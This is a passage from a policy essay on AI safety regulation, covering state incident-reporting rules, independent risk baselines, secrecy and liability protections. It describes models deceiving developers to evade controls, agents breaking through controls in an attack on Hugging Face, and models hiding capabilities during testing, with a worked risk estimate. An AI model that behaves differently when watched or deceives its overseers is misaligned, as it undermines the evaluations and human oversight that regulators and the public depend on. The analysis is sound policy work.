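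It makes sense that developers don't have to estimate the rule's costs or how many of their competitors will comply. Officials should do that, but none of these documents requires them to.

In the US Congress, neither the MONITOR Act nor the draft SAFE AI Act had become law by early December 2026. If the MONITOR Act passed, every approval of a model would be a dated decision, and the agency would need reasons that could withstand a court challenge. Since 1981, US presidents have required federal agencies to estimate the costs and benefits of major regulations, so detailed rules under either bill would probably come with part of an adoption record. The bills themselves would not, because the Congressional Budget Office estimates what a bill will cost but not how many catastrophes it will prevent.

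The state laws also produce much less information about near misses than they seem to. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, but both states define the term narrowly. Loss of control over a model or theft of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The only other incidents that count are harm on the scale of a catastrophe and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

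An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which injured nobody, would be reportable only under the provision on deception. The developer's lawyers could argue that the agents broke through the controls without deceiving anyone, or that the episode didn't show a higher risk of catastrophe. The EU code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches that injure nobody, which makes its criterion better for near misses.

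The public will learn even less, because California's and New York's yearly incident reports will combine the incidents and remove the names. The first reports are due from January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York. Readers who saw only a total of 74 incidents couldn't tell that two of them carried most of the risk, as they did in the nuclear data. Developers may also black out sensitive parts of what they publish, and they have to keep the full versions for only five years. In the example, there is at least a 90% chance that no catastrophe will have happened by then, so the full versions could be deleted before anyone needs them as evidence.

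### Gaming, hidden behaviour and secrecy

Scoring forecasts won't stop sponsors from exaggerating. They could forecast carefully on the questions that will be scored and still inflate the baseline risk, which nobody can score. A better safeguard is to have an independent body estimate the baseline for each danger and require every proposal to use that estimate, as the British government bases its budgets on forecasts from the independent Office for Budget Responsibility. The body could still be wrong, but sponsors couldn't double the estimate to get one bill passed. Developers can also game the tests by fixing only the weaknesses they know testers look for, so testers should keep some of their methods secret and change them regularly.

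More seriously, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. Suppose safeguards fail in 25% of tests but 40% of real attempts, because the model hides what it can do during tests. With 80% compliance, the yearly risk is then about 1.7% instead of 1.2%, and the rule achieves less than half of the expected reduction.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests, with outside experts checking the arguments. One assumption is that a model that can't do a practice task can't do the dangerous task it represents. Another is that testers have found everything the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify such assumptions when the risk is people misusing a model, but see no way at present to justify them when the risk is a model acting on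 its own.

They would let regulators halt development when the justifications are inadequate, which could stop much of today's work on advanced AI. A legislature that doesn't want to go that far can still use their list. The record could give a fairly narrow range for the risk of misuse by criminals, whom human testers can imitate, and a much wider range for the risk from models acting on their own. Regulators could also compare test results with logs from ordinary use, where a model is less likely to respond as if it were being tested.

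Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of how safeguards fail would help attackers. But New York, like California, exempts incident reports and assessments of internal models from its public records law, so outsiders can't check the evidence that matters most. Even officials may struggle to get it, as California says it did with OpenAI. A reasonable compromise would be to let a few independent reviewers read everything, publish their own probabilities, and say whether the evidence supports the official ones. The NRC is a partial model. It gives a plant's owner 30 days to challenge an analysis, then makes the detailed version public.

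Developers and officials may also avoid writing down honest estimates because juries can punish a company for having weighed a risk on paper. California and New York excuse false statements about catastrophic risk if the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time, but this doesn't stop a plaintiff from quoting an accurate and alarming estimate.

Aviation has dealt with this better. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, and those who report promptly can usually avoid penalties for unintentional violations. US law also bars people who sue for damages from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence, though they can still prove the underlying facts in other ways. A legislature could give the same protection to the probability estimates in an adoption record and in the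 developers' assessments behind it, but the protection shouldn't extend to the facts. If a developer's staff had written that its monitoring didn't work and the developer ran the tests anyway, it should still have to answer for that in court.
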